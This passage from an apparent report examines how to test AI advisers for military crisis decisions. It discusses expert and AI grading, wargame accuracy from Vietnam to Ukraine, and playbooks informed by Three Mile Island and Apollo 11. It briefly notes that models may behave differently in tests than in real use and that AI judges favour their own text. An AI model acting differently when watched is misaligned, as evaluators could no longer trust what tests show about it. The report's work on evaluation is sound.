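| The frigates can reach the harbour in two hours | Calculate it |
| They may lawfully block the entrance | Ask several lawyers separately |
| The plan covers the rival's likely countermoves | Have regional experts list countermoves first, then compare |
| The rival has an 80 percent chance of releasing the ship | Leave it ungraded in the exercise |

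The last row needs a track record instead. Leaving it blank is better than filling it with an expert's guess, because readers couldn't see the guess once it was averaged with the other scores. A system that scored 95 percent on the first three rows could still recommend the wrong plan if its forecast were badly off. Organisers therefore still need people to compare complete plans, because small tasks don't test the whole recommendation.

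Pozniak and Sania also want testers to compare people alone, the model alone and people working with the model. The last case matters most for crisis advice, because a model that writes better plans than the staff may still make the staff's decisions worse if they stop looking for its mistakes.

### Expert panels and fluent prose

Experts who know that a plan came from an AI may grade it too low out of suspicion or too high out of excitement. Blind grading prevents this only if the plans look alike. GPT-4's long list in the Taiwan game would have revealed its source. An editor can cut every plan to one page under the same headings, but the cuts may remove the one warning that made a plan good. Giving people and software the page limit at the start is safer.

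A common format also makes a panel less likely to favour a plan because it is well written. Language models can describe a bad plan as clearly as a good one, while a tired officer may describe a sound plan badly. Organisers can measure how much the writing sways a panel by planting faults. They might change one fact in each of ten well-written plans, so that a frigate lacks the fuel to return or a helicopter lands after dark without the equipment for it. If the panel catches six, it probably misses about four in ten real faults of that kind, and the organisers can adjust the system's failure rate accordingly. This method doesn't work for misjudgements of the rival, because nobody knows which ones to plant.

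Graders should mark alone before they talk, so that organisers can measure how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading when most plans pass. Two graders who each approve 90 percent of plans at random will agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

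If the two graders agreed on 85 percent of plans, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their grades would be nearly useless for comparing plans. A high kappa is evidence of consistent grading, but five retired admirals who learned the same theory of deterrence could agree perfectly and all be wrong about the rival.

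### AI judges

Expert panels are too slow to grade thousands of plans, so organisers will be tempted to have another AI do it. Studies cited in *Thumb on the scale* found that AI judges can favour longer answers and text they wrote themselves, and that their verdict can depend on the order of the two answers. Simple precautions include limiting the length of plans, showing the judge each pair in both orders, and using a judge and an adviser from different developers.

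Even then, an AI judge can produce different outcomes when it judges the same action twice. *Thumb on the scale* replayed 378 player actions from nine games about an AI security incident. For each action, the judge set the number that a 20-sided die had to reach, and the die roll stayed the same in every replay. When the judge could only adjust a result from the rulebook, a second run changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes. When it set the number freely, a second run changed 14 to 16 percent. Replacing the judge with another developer's model added only about 3 percentage points, a difference too small to be sure of in nine games.

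For organisers, this makes the scoring guide at least as important as the choice of judge. A guide that sets a starting score and limits how far the judge may move from it should produce more consistent grades. Those grades could still be wrong, since the experiment measured only consistency and had no correct answers to check grades against.

Similar totals can hide disagreement about individual actions. The rulebook passed 271 of the 378 actions and a panel of four AI judges passed 279, but the panel reversed the rulebook's result on 40 of them. Two AI judges could likewise both approve 72 percent of an adviser's plans while one approves a blockade and the other rejects it. The panel also gave no useful warning of its departures from the rulebook. In 1,511 individual rulings, no judge used the option to say it was unsure, and the panel was no more likely to depart from the rulebook when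 its members disagreed more.

Wargamers have long had partial remedies. A British military handbook cited in the paper recommends rotating adjudicators, recording their reasons and confidence, and comparing several methods to see where their results agree. As noted earlier, NATO's wargaming handbook does not accept wargames by themselves as validation tools, and better grading would not change that.

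Organisers should also count how many rulings each conclusion depends on. In the replayed games, one published finding depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games in which it appeared changed every time the researchers reran a judge. Another depended on 190 rulings, and its number changed in only one rerun, by one game. Suppose 400 runs of the seized-ship exercise appear to favour the blockade, but its advantage comes entirely from 12 cases in which the AI ruled that the rival's patrol boats turned back. Before telling ministers that the blockade works, the organisers should have regional experts judge those 12 cases again without seeing the AI's rulings.

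## Wargames compared with what happened afterwards

Regional experts who overrule an AI umpire are still guessing about the rival. The way to test such guesses is to run a game about a real conflict and compare the result with what the two sides did. A few researchers have done this in controlled experiments, mostly with small disputes that were already over. For wars, the evidence is mainly accounts of famous games.

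### Students who acted out real disputes

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, had groups of students act out real conflicts, including a pay dispute between nurses and their managers. In that exercise, five students played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each read a description of their own role, then an account of the dispute, and the group negotiated for about an hour. Groups that had not agreed after 30 minutes had to accept the mediator's help. At the end, each group marked on a list of possible outcomes the one that matched its agreement or, if it had none, the one it thought it was heading for. Of 22 groups, 18 marked the outcome the real nurses and managers had reached.

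Other students read about the conflicts and picked from the same lists without acting anything out. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of how opponents respond to each other, did the same. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts, for a total of eight. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision and the percentage expected from random picks.

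| Conflict | Chance | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a US telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| A steel company's investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
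| Iraq and Syria near war over a river | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Green asked 77 academics, managers and others to guess how accurate the forecasts would be. Their median guess was 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-players. The game theorists did no better than the students who used their own judgement, and the role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256.

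A single role-play was still wrong almost four times in ten, but the most common result across many role-plays was correct for seven of the eight conflicts. This is encouraging for testing crisis advice in games, because it suggests that repeated games provide some information about real opponents even when amateurs play them. The exception was the artists' dispute, in which the Dutch government conceded the artists' demands, an outcome hardly anyone predicted by any method. Role-playing may help least when a government does something surprising, though one case can't establish a pattern.

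### Why eight finished disputes are a friendly test

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, thought Green's first study, if anything, favoured the game theorists, because they had volunteered and had reputations to protect. Armstrong also removed one of the study's six original conflicts, between a drug company's board and the users of one of its drugs, because nobody had played the users. The game theorists had got 84 percent right on that conflict, and without it their average fell from 37 percent to 28. The reason for removing it is sound, since a role-play without an opponent provides little evidence about conflict, but Armstrong applied it after seeing the results.

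Armstrong was not a neutral judge either. He had published earlier research on role-playing, and three of the eight conflicts in the table came from his own experiments. He had also told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green reasonably addressed the reviewers' concerns. To his credit, Armstrong disclosed this and asked people who believed in game theory to repeat the study.

The answer lists made the task easier than real forecasting. For six of the eight conflicts, researchers wrote the list after the conflict had ended, so the right answer was certain to be among the three to six options. Nobody can give ministers a list that is certain to include what will happen to the seized ship. If the rival did something unlisted, such as handing the ship to a third country, every forecast from the list would be wrong.

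The effective sample is also smaller than 105, because groups role-playing the same conflict tend to get similar results, as do exercises from one scenario family. The uncertainty therefore depends mostly on the number of conflicts, which is eight. With conflicts as the unit of analysis, the 95 percent range for the role-players' accuracy is about 45 to 79 percent, assuming that future crises resemble these eight.

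Only one of the eight disputes involved armies. In 1975, Iraq and Syria massed troops on their border after Syria began filling a reservoir on the Euphrates. Nine out of ten role-plays ended as the real dispute did, with Syria releasing more water. That is the best result in the table, but six of the eight game theorists also predicted this outcome, as did half of the students who used their own judgement.

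Finally, each forecast concerned a single decision by a few people, whereas a military crisis can require several decisions in a row. If a game had a 62 percent chance of predicting each decision correctly, and the chances were independent, it would predict three in a row correctly 24 percent of the time.

### Trying it with language models

In 2005 Green found no comparable studies except his own and Armstrong's, and no outside team seems to have repeated them since. Several experiments with language models resemble his, but each leaves out something important.

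*LLMs as Strategic Actors* has the most similar format. It uses simulations from university courses, in which players pick actions from fixed lists. But it scores models against students who had played before, so a high score means that a model plays like those students, whether or not a real government would do the same.

Other researchers compare models with history, usually the Cuban missile crisis. *From Script to Stage* (2025) started from the request "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis" and scored how closely the simulated leaders followed the real ones. A model can score well from memory, as in the Napoleonic games described earlier. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) ran a simplified version of the crisis 60 times, and 93 percent of the games ended in de-escalation, as the real crisis did. But in the 43 games that lasted four steps, the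 first three steps matched history only 54, 44 and 35 percent of the time. Games that reach the historical outcome through different steps would be a poor guide to what a rival will do next.

A fairer test needs a conflict that began after the model's training data ended. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, used the first days of the 2026 war between Iran, Israel and the United States. They asked models 42 questions at 11 points in the war, giving them only the news available at each point. The models were more reliable about economics and logistics than about politics among many actors, which is the part ministers most need in the seized-ship case. The study tested forecasts and did not include a wargame.

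A proper replication would combine the two designs. Organisers would pick unresolved disputes, list the possible outcomes in advance, have groups of people and groups of models act out each dispute, and seal the results until the real parties decide.

### Vietnam: the Sigma games

The best-known case of a correct warning is a series of Pentagon games about Vietnam, played from 1962 to 1967. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes games that each took almost 1,000 hours of work and had very senior players, including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. The American team repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into submission, even as the scenarios, rules and players changed.

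*1964 U.S. WAR GAME AN ACCURATE FORECAST OF FAILURE IN VIETNAM* (Kempster, 1985) describes a game, apparently one of the series, held in late summer 1964, a few months before the United States began its sustained bombing. General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam. His team responded to the bombing in the game by sending more troops south, and the game ended with the bombing still under way and South Vietnam in a worse position than ever.

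The games correctly predicted that bombing would fail, that the war would be long and that American public opinion would be important. They probably did well because the players representing North Vietnam understood what it wanted. In 1962 that team explained that it meant to win even if it took years, while the Americans seemed to want only to avoid losing.

Schneider and Ganz mention no wrong predictions. There may have been few, but they mainly asked why a correct warning had so little effect, and nobody seems to have checked the games' predictions one by one. By 1966 the war was well under way, so players in the later games were partly describing what they could already see. The games also provide little evidence about what would have worked, because the American team relied on bombing in all of them. According to Kempster, the officials behind the 1964 study could not suggest any strategy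 that would have prevented a communist victory.

Repetition makes the Sigma results more convincing than a single game would be. But the players came from the same government, and Kempster reports that the committee behind the 1964 game had doubted the case for bombing from the start. Bundy, General Curtis LeMay and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, attacked the games as biased, and one complaint was that they gave too little weight to airpower. They were wrong about Vietnam, but it was reasonable to ask whether the games were biased. A record of how well earlier games had matched later events would have helped to answer that question.

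Policy did not change. Kempster writes that President Johnson probably read the results, but Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went further than McNamara.

### Ukraine: the right map, the wrong air war

In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Marine Corps University ran a four-day game about the first days of such an invasion. In *The Wargame Before the War*, Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022) compared the game with events on about the fifth day of the war. One of them had run the game, and the other two had played Russia and Ukraine.

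| | In the game | In the war's first days |
|---|---|---|
| Russian advances | Past Kharkiv towards the Dnieper, and quickly out of Crimea | Much the same |
| Russian firepower | Held back in the hope of a quick surrender | Held back, apparently for the same reason |
| Strikes in the first 24 hours | All against the air force and air defences | Almost the same number, but against many kinds of target |
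| Ukrainian air force | Virtually gone by day three | Still flying more than 30 sorties a day |
| Start of the main ground attack | After days of air and missile strikes | At the same time as the strikes |
| Ukrainian troops in Kharkiv | Three brigades left to counterattack | Stayed and held the city |

Lacey and colleagues attribute the difference between the game's air war and the real one to the choice of targets. The Russian players concentrated their missiles on the targets that mattered most for control of the sky, while the real Russian command did not. They add that a game can hardly model how President Zelenskyy's leadership affected people's will to fight.

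In the game, Russian troops advanced with strong air support through uncontested skies. The real troops reached roughly the same places without that support, so the match on the ground is weaker evidence that the game was accurate than it looks. The game may have made two errors that cancelled out, with air support too effective and the ground advance too slow for the support it had.

The comparison was also generous to the game. Lacey and colleagues write that nearly everything in the war had either happened in the game or come up in the players' discussions. Officers can discuss a great many possibilities in four days, so a game that gets credit for all of them will look accurate almost whatever happens. The comparison was also made before it was clear whether the Russian army would absorb its lessons and renew its advance, as Lacey and colleagues expected. The army did attack again in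 the east, but by early April it had withdrawn from around Kyiv.

The wargame historian John Curry judged professional games about the same war much more harshly. In *Ukraine 2022* (Curry 2022), he writes that they wrongly had Ukraine falling quickly. His own simple game, based on historical rates of advance and the slowness of fighting in cities, matched the real pace better, though he admits that this could have been luck.

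### Errors that Curry found in old games

Curry had already spent years recovering declassified games. In *Professional wargaming* (Curry, 2020), he reviews a sample that runs from British Army rules of 1896 to games about Ukraine, and finds significant errors throughout, some of them in basic numbers. In Cold War rulebooks published between 1976 and 1984, the chance of a hit ranges from 6 to 96 percent for what looks like the same tank engagement, and from 26 to 83 percent for one anti-tank missile. At most one figure in each range can be right, and a player who won under one rulebook might well have lost under another.

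Other games left out supply problems that could have been decisive. Curry argues that until the mid-1970s, Soviet divisions had so few supply trucks that an invasion of Western Europe would have run out of supplies in three days if NATO had fought back, though no war tested his calculation. He found no sign that the professional games of the time accounted for the truck shortage.

Even celebrated wargames can leave out things that later matter. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said in 1950 that games at the Naval War College had prepared the navy for everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. Curry points out that the rules also lacked Japan's long-range torpedo, which the US Navy did not understand until 1943. The designers could not include a weapon they had never heard of, and an AI system that designs games from published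 sources would likewise miss weapons those sources don't cover.

Curry still considers wargames invaluable for training and for thinking through a problem. His sample covers only games with surviving, open records, so it shows that serious errors occur but not how often.

### Prescient games and forgotten ones

Nobody knows how often wargames are right, because nobody has a full list of them. Suppose organisers run 200 games about possible crises, and 40 turn out to be correct. Historians and journalists later cover 20 of the correct ones, because a fulfilled warning makes a good story, and only 4 of the other 160. Readers who know of only those 24 games would conclude that wargames are right 83 percent of the time, when the true figure is 20 percent.

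After a disaster, people recall exercises that seemed to predict it. They recalled a 2019 pandemic exercise when Covid-19 arrived, and *The Hormuz Catastrophe*, an opinion article (Steinbock, 2026), presents earlier Israeli and American wargames as warnings about the war with Iran. Those warnings may have been excellent, but nobody can tell how many other games predicted an easy victory.

Some failed wargames also become famous. Halstead's *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars* cites a newspaper report that American officers ran eight tabletop games to test plans for Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, and that Ukrainian officials later said war no longer worked that way. Wargamers replied that the criticism ignored the context of the games. The games that are forgotten are mostly ordinary ones whose forecasts were dull, vague or slightly wrong.

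Sponsors also influence which results the public hears about. Schneider (2023), in *The Promise (and Pitfalls) of Wargames for Policy*, notes that organisations have changed rules to get the outcome they wanted and leaked results that helped their cause. She thinks the main value of a wargame is in showing why people made their choices and how those choices led to an outcome, not in prediction.

Green's results suggest that Schneider's advice is slightly too strict, since his role-players predicted decisions better than the alternatives. But he asked a narrow question and played each conflict at least ten times. For a single large game about a war, her advice is safer. By her standard, the Ukraine game was valuable because it showed why a Russian commander might hold back firepower, and that insight holds even though the game was wrong about the air force.

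### A register of games

A hit rate needs a register that organisers fill in before each game starts. An entry for a seized-ship game might look like this, with invented results:

| What the register records | Example |
|---|---|
| The question and its condition | If frigates block the harbour, does the rival release the ship and crew within two days? |
| Rules, players and umpires | The full rulebook, the names, and any assumptions that experts dispute |
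| Number of games planned | 20, all of which count |
| Result | Release in 13 games of 20 |
| Forecast by specialists who did not play | 40 percent chance of release |
| Who scores it, and when | An office that did not run the game, three days after a blockade starts |
| What really happened | Blank until somebody blocks a harbour |

The specialists' forecast is needed to tell whether the game added anything, which is also why Green had students use their own judgement. Fixing the question in advance prevents people from searching four days of discussion for a remark that came true.

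Most entries would stay blank in the last row, because governments seldom do what a given game assumed. Leaders might also take a game's warning and choose differently, which would prevent its prediction from coming true. If one condition in five came about, a register would need 300 entries to get 60 scored ones, and the resulting hit rate would have a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points. Filling it would keep 150 people busy for a year if each game took as much work as a Sigma game. Small, frequent disputes, such as detained trawlers, are a sensible place to start because a few people can play a short game about one in an afternoon.

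The Hoover Institution, where Schneider works, is building an open archive of wargames. The archive will help researchers find errors, as Curry did, but they can calculate a hit rate from it only if organisers deposit every game before they know how events turn out. Governments could keep a secret register of classified games and publish only the totals.

### When the game is the measuring instrument

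Until such a register exists, a government that scores its AI adviser in wargames won't know how accurate those scores are. Suppose that one system's plans would work 90 percent of the time and another's 60 percent, and that a wargame correctly classifies 80 percent of the plans that would work and 80 percent of those that would fail. The better system would then pass 74 percent of its exercises (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and the worse one 56 percent (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). The gap would shrink from 30 points to 18, and organisers would need nearly four times as many exercises to detect it with the same confidence as they would if the game were always correct.

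More exercises can fix that kind of random error, but they can't fix a game that is wrong in the same direction every time. If the rules make missile strikes too effective, a system that recommends strikes will beat one that recommends talks, however many games are played.

An AI umpire could add its own errors. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) gave models every player's orders in the board game Diplomacy and asked for the resulting position. GPT-6-Sol got the whole position right 41 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a crude method that carried out every order as written. A much smaller model trained on examples reached 65 percent. Diplomacy has fixed rules, so an ordinary program can work out the right answer every time. There are no such rules for how a rival navy reacts to a blockade, and no large set of real blockades to train a model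 on.

Besides having experts judge the decisive rulings again, organisers can run the exercise at both ends of the plausible range for each disputed assumption, such as how often warning shots make patrol boats turn back. If the system outperforms the human staff both when 20 percent of boats turn back and when 80 percent do, the disputed number doesn't matter much. If it does better only at 80 percent, its good score depends on an assumption about how the rival's patrol boats behave, and the organisers should tell ministers so.

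## Playbooks written in advance, and how such plans have fared

Ministers can do little with a warning about patrol boats if they first hear it three hours before they must decide. Given the same warning months earlier, planners could have changed the plan or written another in case the boats kept coming. Playbooks come from that kind of early planning. Armies, power station operators and health departments wrote them long before AI, so we can draw some lessons from their experience.

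### Writing an entry for the seized ship

An AI system could help with most of the steps, but people would have to answer for the result. For the seized ship, the work might go like this:

1. Planners and the AI system each list contingencies, and the planners merge the lists. In one contingency, a rival navy seizes a merchant ship and heads for port.
2. The system drafts several responses, such as a protest, a raid, or a blockade with a private offer of inspection. Lawyers, naval officers and regional specialists rewrite them.
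3. Staff write down what each response assumes. The blockade assumes that two frigates are close enough, that the law permits it and that the rival's president can make the navy give way.
4. A red team attacks the draft. It should include people as well as a model from another developer, since a model may overlook the same faults when it reviews a plan as when it writes one.
5. Planners repair what they can. Ministers then approve the entry, reject it or send it back. Approval means only that they would consider the response, and they still decide on the day whether to use it.
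6. Planners set a trigger and an expiry date.
7. Staff rehearse the entry, sometimes in a crisis that looks like the right one but isn't.

The finished entry might fit on a page. The contents here are invented:

| Part of the entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Rival government vessels have seized a merchant ship, it is still at sea, and nobody has died |
| Response | Two frigates block the harbour mouth without boarding any ship, while the foreign minister privately offers a joint inspection |
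| Do not use if | The rival has already flown the crew ashore |
| Weakest assumption | The president can order the navy to release the ship |
| Red team's best attack | Fishing boats ram the frigates |
| Change made after the attack | The frigates withdraw two miles if unarmed boats approach, and ministers decide what happens next |
| Chance of release within two days | AI system 80 percent, regional specialists 40 to 70 percent |
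| Expires | After six months, or as soon as the rival changes its president or naval chief |

With this page, ministers could spend their three hours on the trigger, the weakest assumption and anything that has changed since the last review. They would also see that the specialists were less optimistic than the AI system, which they could easily miss if they were given only a single number during a crisis.

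A playbook also avoids part of the problem of models behaving differently in tests than in real use. The system gave its advice months earlier, so ministers use the same text that reviewers checked, even if the developer has since replaced the model.

### How many situations reviewers can check

If the right response to a ship's seizure depends on eight yes-or-no facts, such as whether anyone has died and whether the ship is still at sea, there are 2^8 = 256 possible situations. Reviewing them all at two hours each would take 512 hours, or about 13 weeks for one person and two weeks for a team of six, which a government could easily staff.

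The number of situations grows quickly, though. Ten facts with four possible values each give 4^10 = 1,048,576 situations, and reviewing those would take about 2.1 million hours, over a year's work for a thousand people. Even if planners removed the impossible combinations, too many would remain to review. An AI system could draft a million responses, but nobody would read most of them.

Planners therefore group situations that seem to need the same response. If they decide that only three of the eight yes-or-no facts matter, they have eight groups of 32 situations. Reviewing one situation from each group takes 16 hours instead of 512.

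The saving depends on whether they are right that the other five facts don't matter. Suppose the blockade would go badly wrong if three of those facts coincided: the fishing fleet is out, it is dark, and the admiral is acting without orders. That describes 4 of the 32 situations in the group. A reviewer who picks one situation at random has a one-in-eight chance of picking a bad one, and picking five raises the chance of including one only to about even. Everyone else who reads the entry sees one approved response and no sign of the exceptions.

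A good red team would search each group for the situation in which the response does worst, rather than pick one at random. This search is probably one of the best uses of AI in the process. A program can go through all 32 and pass the five most worrying to people, who judge whether the worry is justified.

For the larger problem, software testers choose test cases so that every pair of values appears together at least once. For ten facts with four values each, a few dozen well-chosen cases are enough. These would expose a response that fails whenever the fishing fleet is out after dark, but they could easily miss the example above, in which three facts have to coincide.

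### Choosing the right entry on the day

Detailed playbooks also make the correct entry harder to find, because staff must get more facts right. If staff judge each fact correctly 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they would open the wrong entry in about a third of crises when the playbook has 256 entries that depend on eight facts (1 − 0.95^8). With eight broad entries that depend on three facts, they would do so in about one crisis in seven (1 − 0.95^3), although the response would suit the situation less exactly.

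Even after peacetime review, someone must still judge on the day whether this crisis is the one the planners had in mind. The trigger for the blockade requires that nobody has died, but the first reports may mention a body in the water that could be a sailor or a fisherman, or the reports could be wrong. The planners will also have made assumptions they didn't write down, and no trigger can show that one of those has changed.

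Ministers could ask the AI system which playbook entry applies. Staff can check its answer if the entry's trigger consists of observable facts. But if the choice depends on what the rival intends, ministers are still relying, even with a playbook, on a judgement that nobody can check in three hours. A novel crisis is worse still, because the closest entry may fit poorly but look adequate.

### Three Mile Island and procedures that need no diagnosis

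Nuclear engineers faced this matching problem after March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the citizens' group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes and that the reactor lost more than a third of its coolant in the first 100 minutes. The accident would have stayed minor if the operators had realised that the valve was open, or if they had left the high-pressure pumps running, which they could have done without knowing where the water was going.

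The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that equipment failures and poor training helped keep operators from recognising the plant's actual condition. The written procedures made matters worse. The commission called them very confusing and thought operators could read them as supporting the wrong actions they took. After an earlier, similar accident at another plant, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had noticed that operators there mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but no new ones reached the operators.

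Better wording would have solved only part of the problem. Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident before they knew which steps to follow. Even a correct diagnosis did not help much if the equipment named in the procedure was out of order.

IAEA's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985), from the UN's nuclear agency, describes the alternatives that engineers then developed. The older, event-oriented procedures mostly dealt with one initial fault at a time, and covering more events meant writing more procedures. Three newer kinds start from what operators can observe:

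- Symptom-oriented procedures link each abnormal reading to an action that brings it back within limits.
- Function-oriented procedures combine the readings that concern one safety function, such as removing heat, and restore that function if it is failing.
- State-oriented procedures combine all the readings into a description of the plant's state. Each state has its own actions, however the plant got there, and the number of states is finite.

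This approach also groups accidents, but by what operators can see instead of by what went wrong. The actions may not be the best ones for the particular accident, but they are meant to keep the plant safe until somebody has worked out what happened.

Many plants kept the event-oriented procedures too, because those give the best actions when the diagnosis is right. The two sets can contradict each other, so someone has to decide which takes priority. In one country described by the IAEA, the control-room crew followed the event procedure while a technical adviser watched the overall state of the plant. If certain limits were crossed, the adviser ordered the crew to switch to the other set. A cabinet could copy this by having one officer do nothing but watch for a few danger signs, such as a death or a submarine leaving port, and giving that officer the authority to say that the blockade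 entry no longer applies.

The change took years. According to NRC's *Task HF4*, the US nuclear regulator told every plant in December 1982 to submit a package for upgrading its procedures and began auditing the results in 1984.

*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the new symptom-based approach, says it could work but warns that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, which may lead operators to respond ineffectively. Crews using the new procedures still had to think for themselves. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, found cases in which crews had formed their own view of the situation, which let them cope with problems the procedures did not fully cover.

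A symptom-based entry for the strait might apply whenever a rival is carrying captured citizens towards its territory and nobody has died. The response would be to slow the rival, open a private channel and do nothing irreversible. The entry would suit a ferry or a research vessel as well as a cargo ship, and staff could use it before they knew who had ordered the seizure.

A crisis playbook would be less dependable than a reactor procedure. Engineers know what water does to a hot reactor core, and the core does not behave differently because a procedure exists. A rival may see two frigates at its harbour as a threat rather than a delaying move. If it has obtained the playbook, it can also arrange events to meet the trigger conditions.

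### Contingencies that occur to nobody

All of this assumes that planners have thought of the contingency. In a 1987 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that nobody, however rigorous, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He was defending games, in which an opponent makes moves that a player would never have come up with by analyzing the problem alone.

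An AI system could play the opponent many times. Forethought's proposed scenario tool would also identify unlikely outcomes with serious effects and points where a small change would alter the result. Forethought thinks such a tool could be useful without strong validation if it helps people consider more possibilities. That standard is reasonable for listing contingencies, because even an unlikely event belongs on the list if being unprepared for it would do serious harm.

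Some critics of AI in nuclear planning fear that it will narrow planners' imagination. They use "synthetic foresight" to mean AI-generated futures so vivid and consistent that people treat them as predictions. Repetition can make an extreme outcome seem normal, and a confident description of a rival's motives can hide that its behaviour was ambiguous. If a government changes its military posture because of the simulations, the rival may see the change as hostile and respond, which seems to confirm the simulations.

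Suppose the system generates 400 versions of the seizure and the rival opens fire in 300 of them. Those 300 versions are not separate pieces of evidence about the rival, because one model produced them all. But planners might assume that the rival will shoot and write a playbook entry in which the frigates fire first.

The worry that AI scenarios lead planners to consider fewer possibilities is plausible but largely theoretical. It draws on research into how readily people defer to computers and on simulations in which models escalated, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on planners. The limited evidence from the CIA's Snow Globe game points the other way, since most of the players who answered the survey said their assistant had suggested an option they had missed. Both effects could also happen together, because a model can search far more branches than a staff can while treating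 the rival in every branch as one rational actor with a single aim.

Planners can reduce the risk by writing their own list before they look at the system's. They can then use the overlap to estimate roughly how many contingencies both lists missed. Suppose the staff list 40 contingencies, the AI lists 50, and 25 appear on both lists. The AI has found 25 of the staff's 40, or 62.5 percent. If it found the same share of all the contingencies that matter, the total is 50 / 0.625 = 80. The merged list has 65 entries, so about 15 are missing.

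Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Here the estimate is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that the two lists are independent. The model learned from texts by people who think much like the staff, so the model and the staff are likely to overlook the same things. Even an underestimate would give officials reason not to treat the merged list as complete.

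### Apollo 11: a list made days before launch

In *Oral History 2 Transcript*, Kranz (1999) recalls serving as flight director for one of the last training runs before the first Moon landing. The trainers set off a series of computer alarms that the team had never studied, and the guidance officer, Steve Bales, called off the simulated landing.

Kranz thought his team had done everything right. The simulation supervisor, Richard Koos, told them they should have checked whether guidance, navigation and the thrusters were still working, and considered an abort only if something else was wrong. Kranz was furious, but he ordered Bales to write rules for every program alarm. Bales called that night to say Koos was right, and the team spent the next day practising alarms.

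Accounts differ on when the run took place. Hersch, in *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*, dates it to 5 July 1969, 11 days before launch. In an interview quoted in collectSPACE's *Jack Garman, NASA engineer who 'saved' Apollo 11 from alarms, dies* (2016), Jack Garman, a young computer specialist who supported Bales, remembered it as a few months before the flight. Garman had helped the trainers choose the errors, and afterwards he wrote the list. This meant deciding which alarms required an abort and which the controllers could ignore, according to Monash Lens' *Koos control*. Garman's *Computer Overload and The Apollo 11 Lunar Landing* shows the pencil-written sheet, which lay under the plexiglass on his console.

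During the real descent, with about seven and a half minutes to go, the computer displayed alarm 1202. Garman found it on the sheet and reported that the landing could continue if the alarm did not recur too often. Bales told Kranz to go on. Four more alarms followed, three of them within about 40 seconds. One had a different number, but Garman shouted that it was the same type.

Nobody had foreseen the cause. *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter to NASA from the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, which wrote the software, explains that a radar switch was in a position where the radar electronics flooded the computer with meaningless signals. The crew's checklist had specified that position. The signals took up about 15 percent of the computer's time, but the engineers had allowed about 10 percent for unknown demands.

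Some people knew how the radar electronics worked, and many others knew what a 15 percent loss would do to the landing program, but the two groups had never discussed it. The simulators did not reproduce the connection in enough detail to reveal the fault. Fred Martin, then at MIT, recalls in NASA's *Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal* that the explanation reached Houston only during the final countdown to liftoff from the Moon.

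Garman could therefore use his list without diagnosing the fault. He needed to know the alarm's number and how often it came back. He also relied on software that others had designed to restart the overloaded computer and resume only its important jobs. Peter Adler, who helped write the software, recalls in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (1998) that MIT had tested this extensively. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory did not regard the design as foolproof, because a permanent overload would have been very dangerous and a programmer might have left a crucial job off the restart list.

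A similar habit helped on Apollo 13. Kranz recalls that during preparations for Apollo 9, a trainer criticised his team for leaving the lunar module fully powered when there was trouble. The team began writing emergency checklists for saving electricity. The team turned to these first a year later, when an oxygen tank exploded in the command ship and the crew depended on the lunar module to survive.

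A foreign ministry can't copy Garman's list directly. He could go through every alarm code because the computer had a limited set, all written by its designers, but a rival's moves don't come from a fixed set. A government could more easily copy Kranz, who demanded a written rule immediately after the exercise and had the team practise it the next day.

### The pandemic playbook and Crimson Contagion

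The US government had a relevant playbook and a recent exercise when Covid-19 arrived, but neither led to a well-prepared response. The National Security Council staff had written the *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats and Biological Incidents* in 2016, after the slow international reaction to Ebola in West Africa. Its 69 pages list questions and decisions for officials at each stage of an outbreak, such as whether health workers have enough protective equipment and, if they don't, whether to release supplies from the national stockpile. The playbook includes new coronaviruses among the threats.

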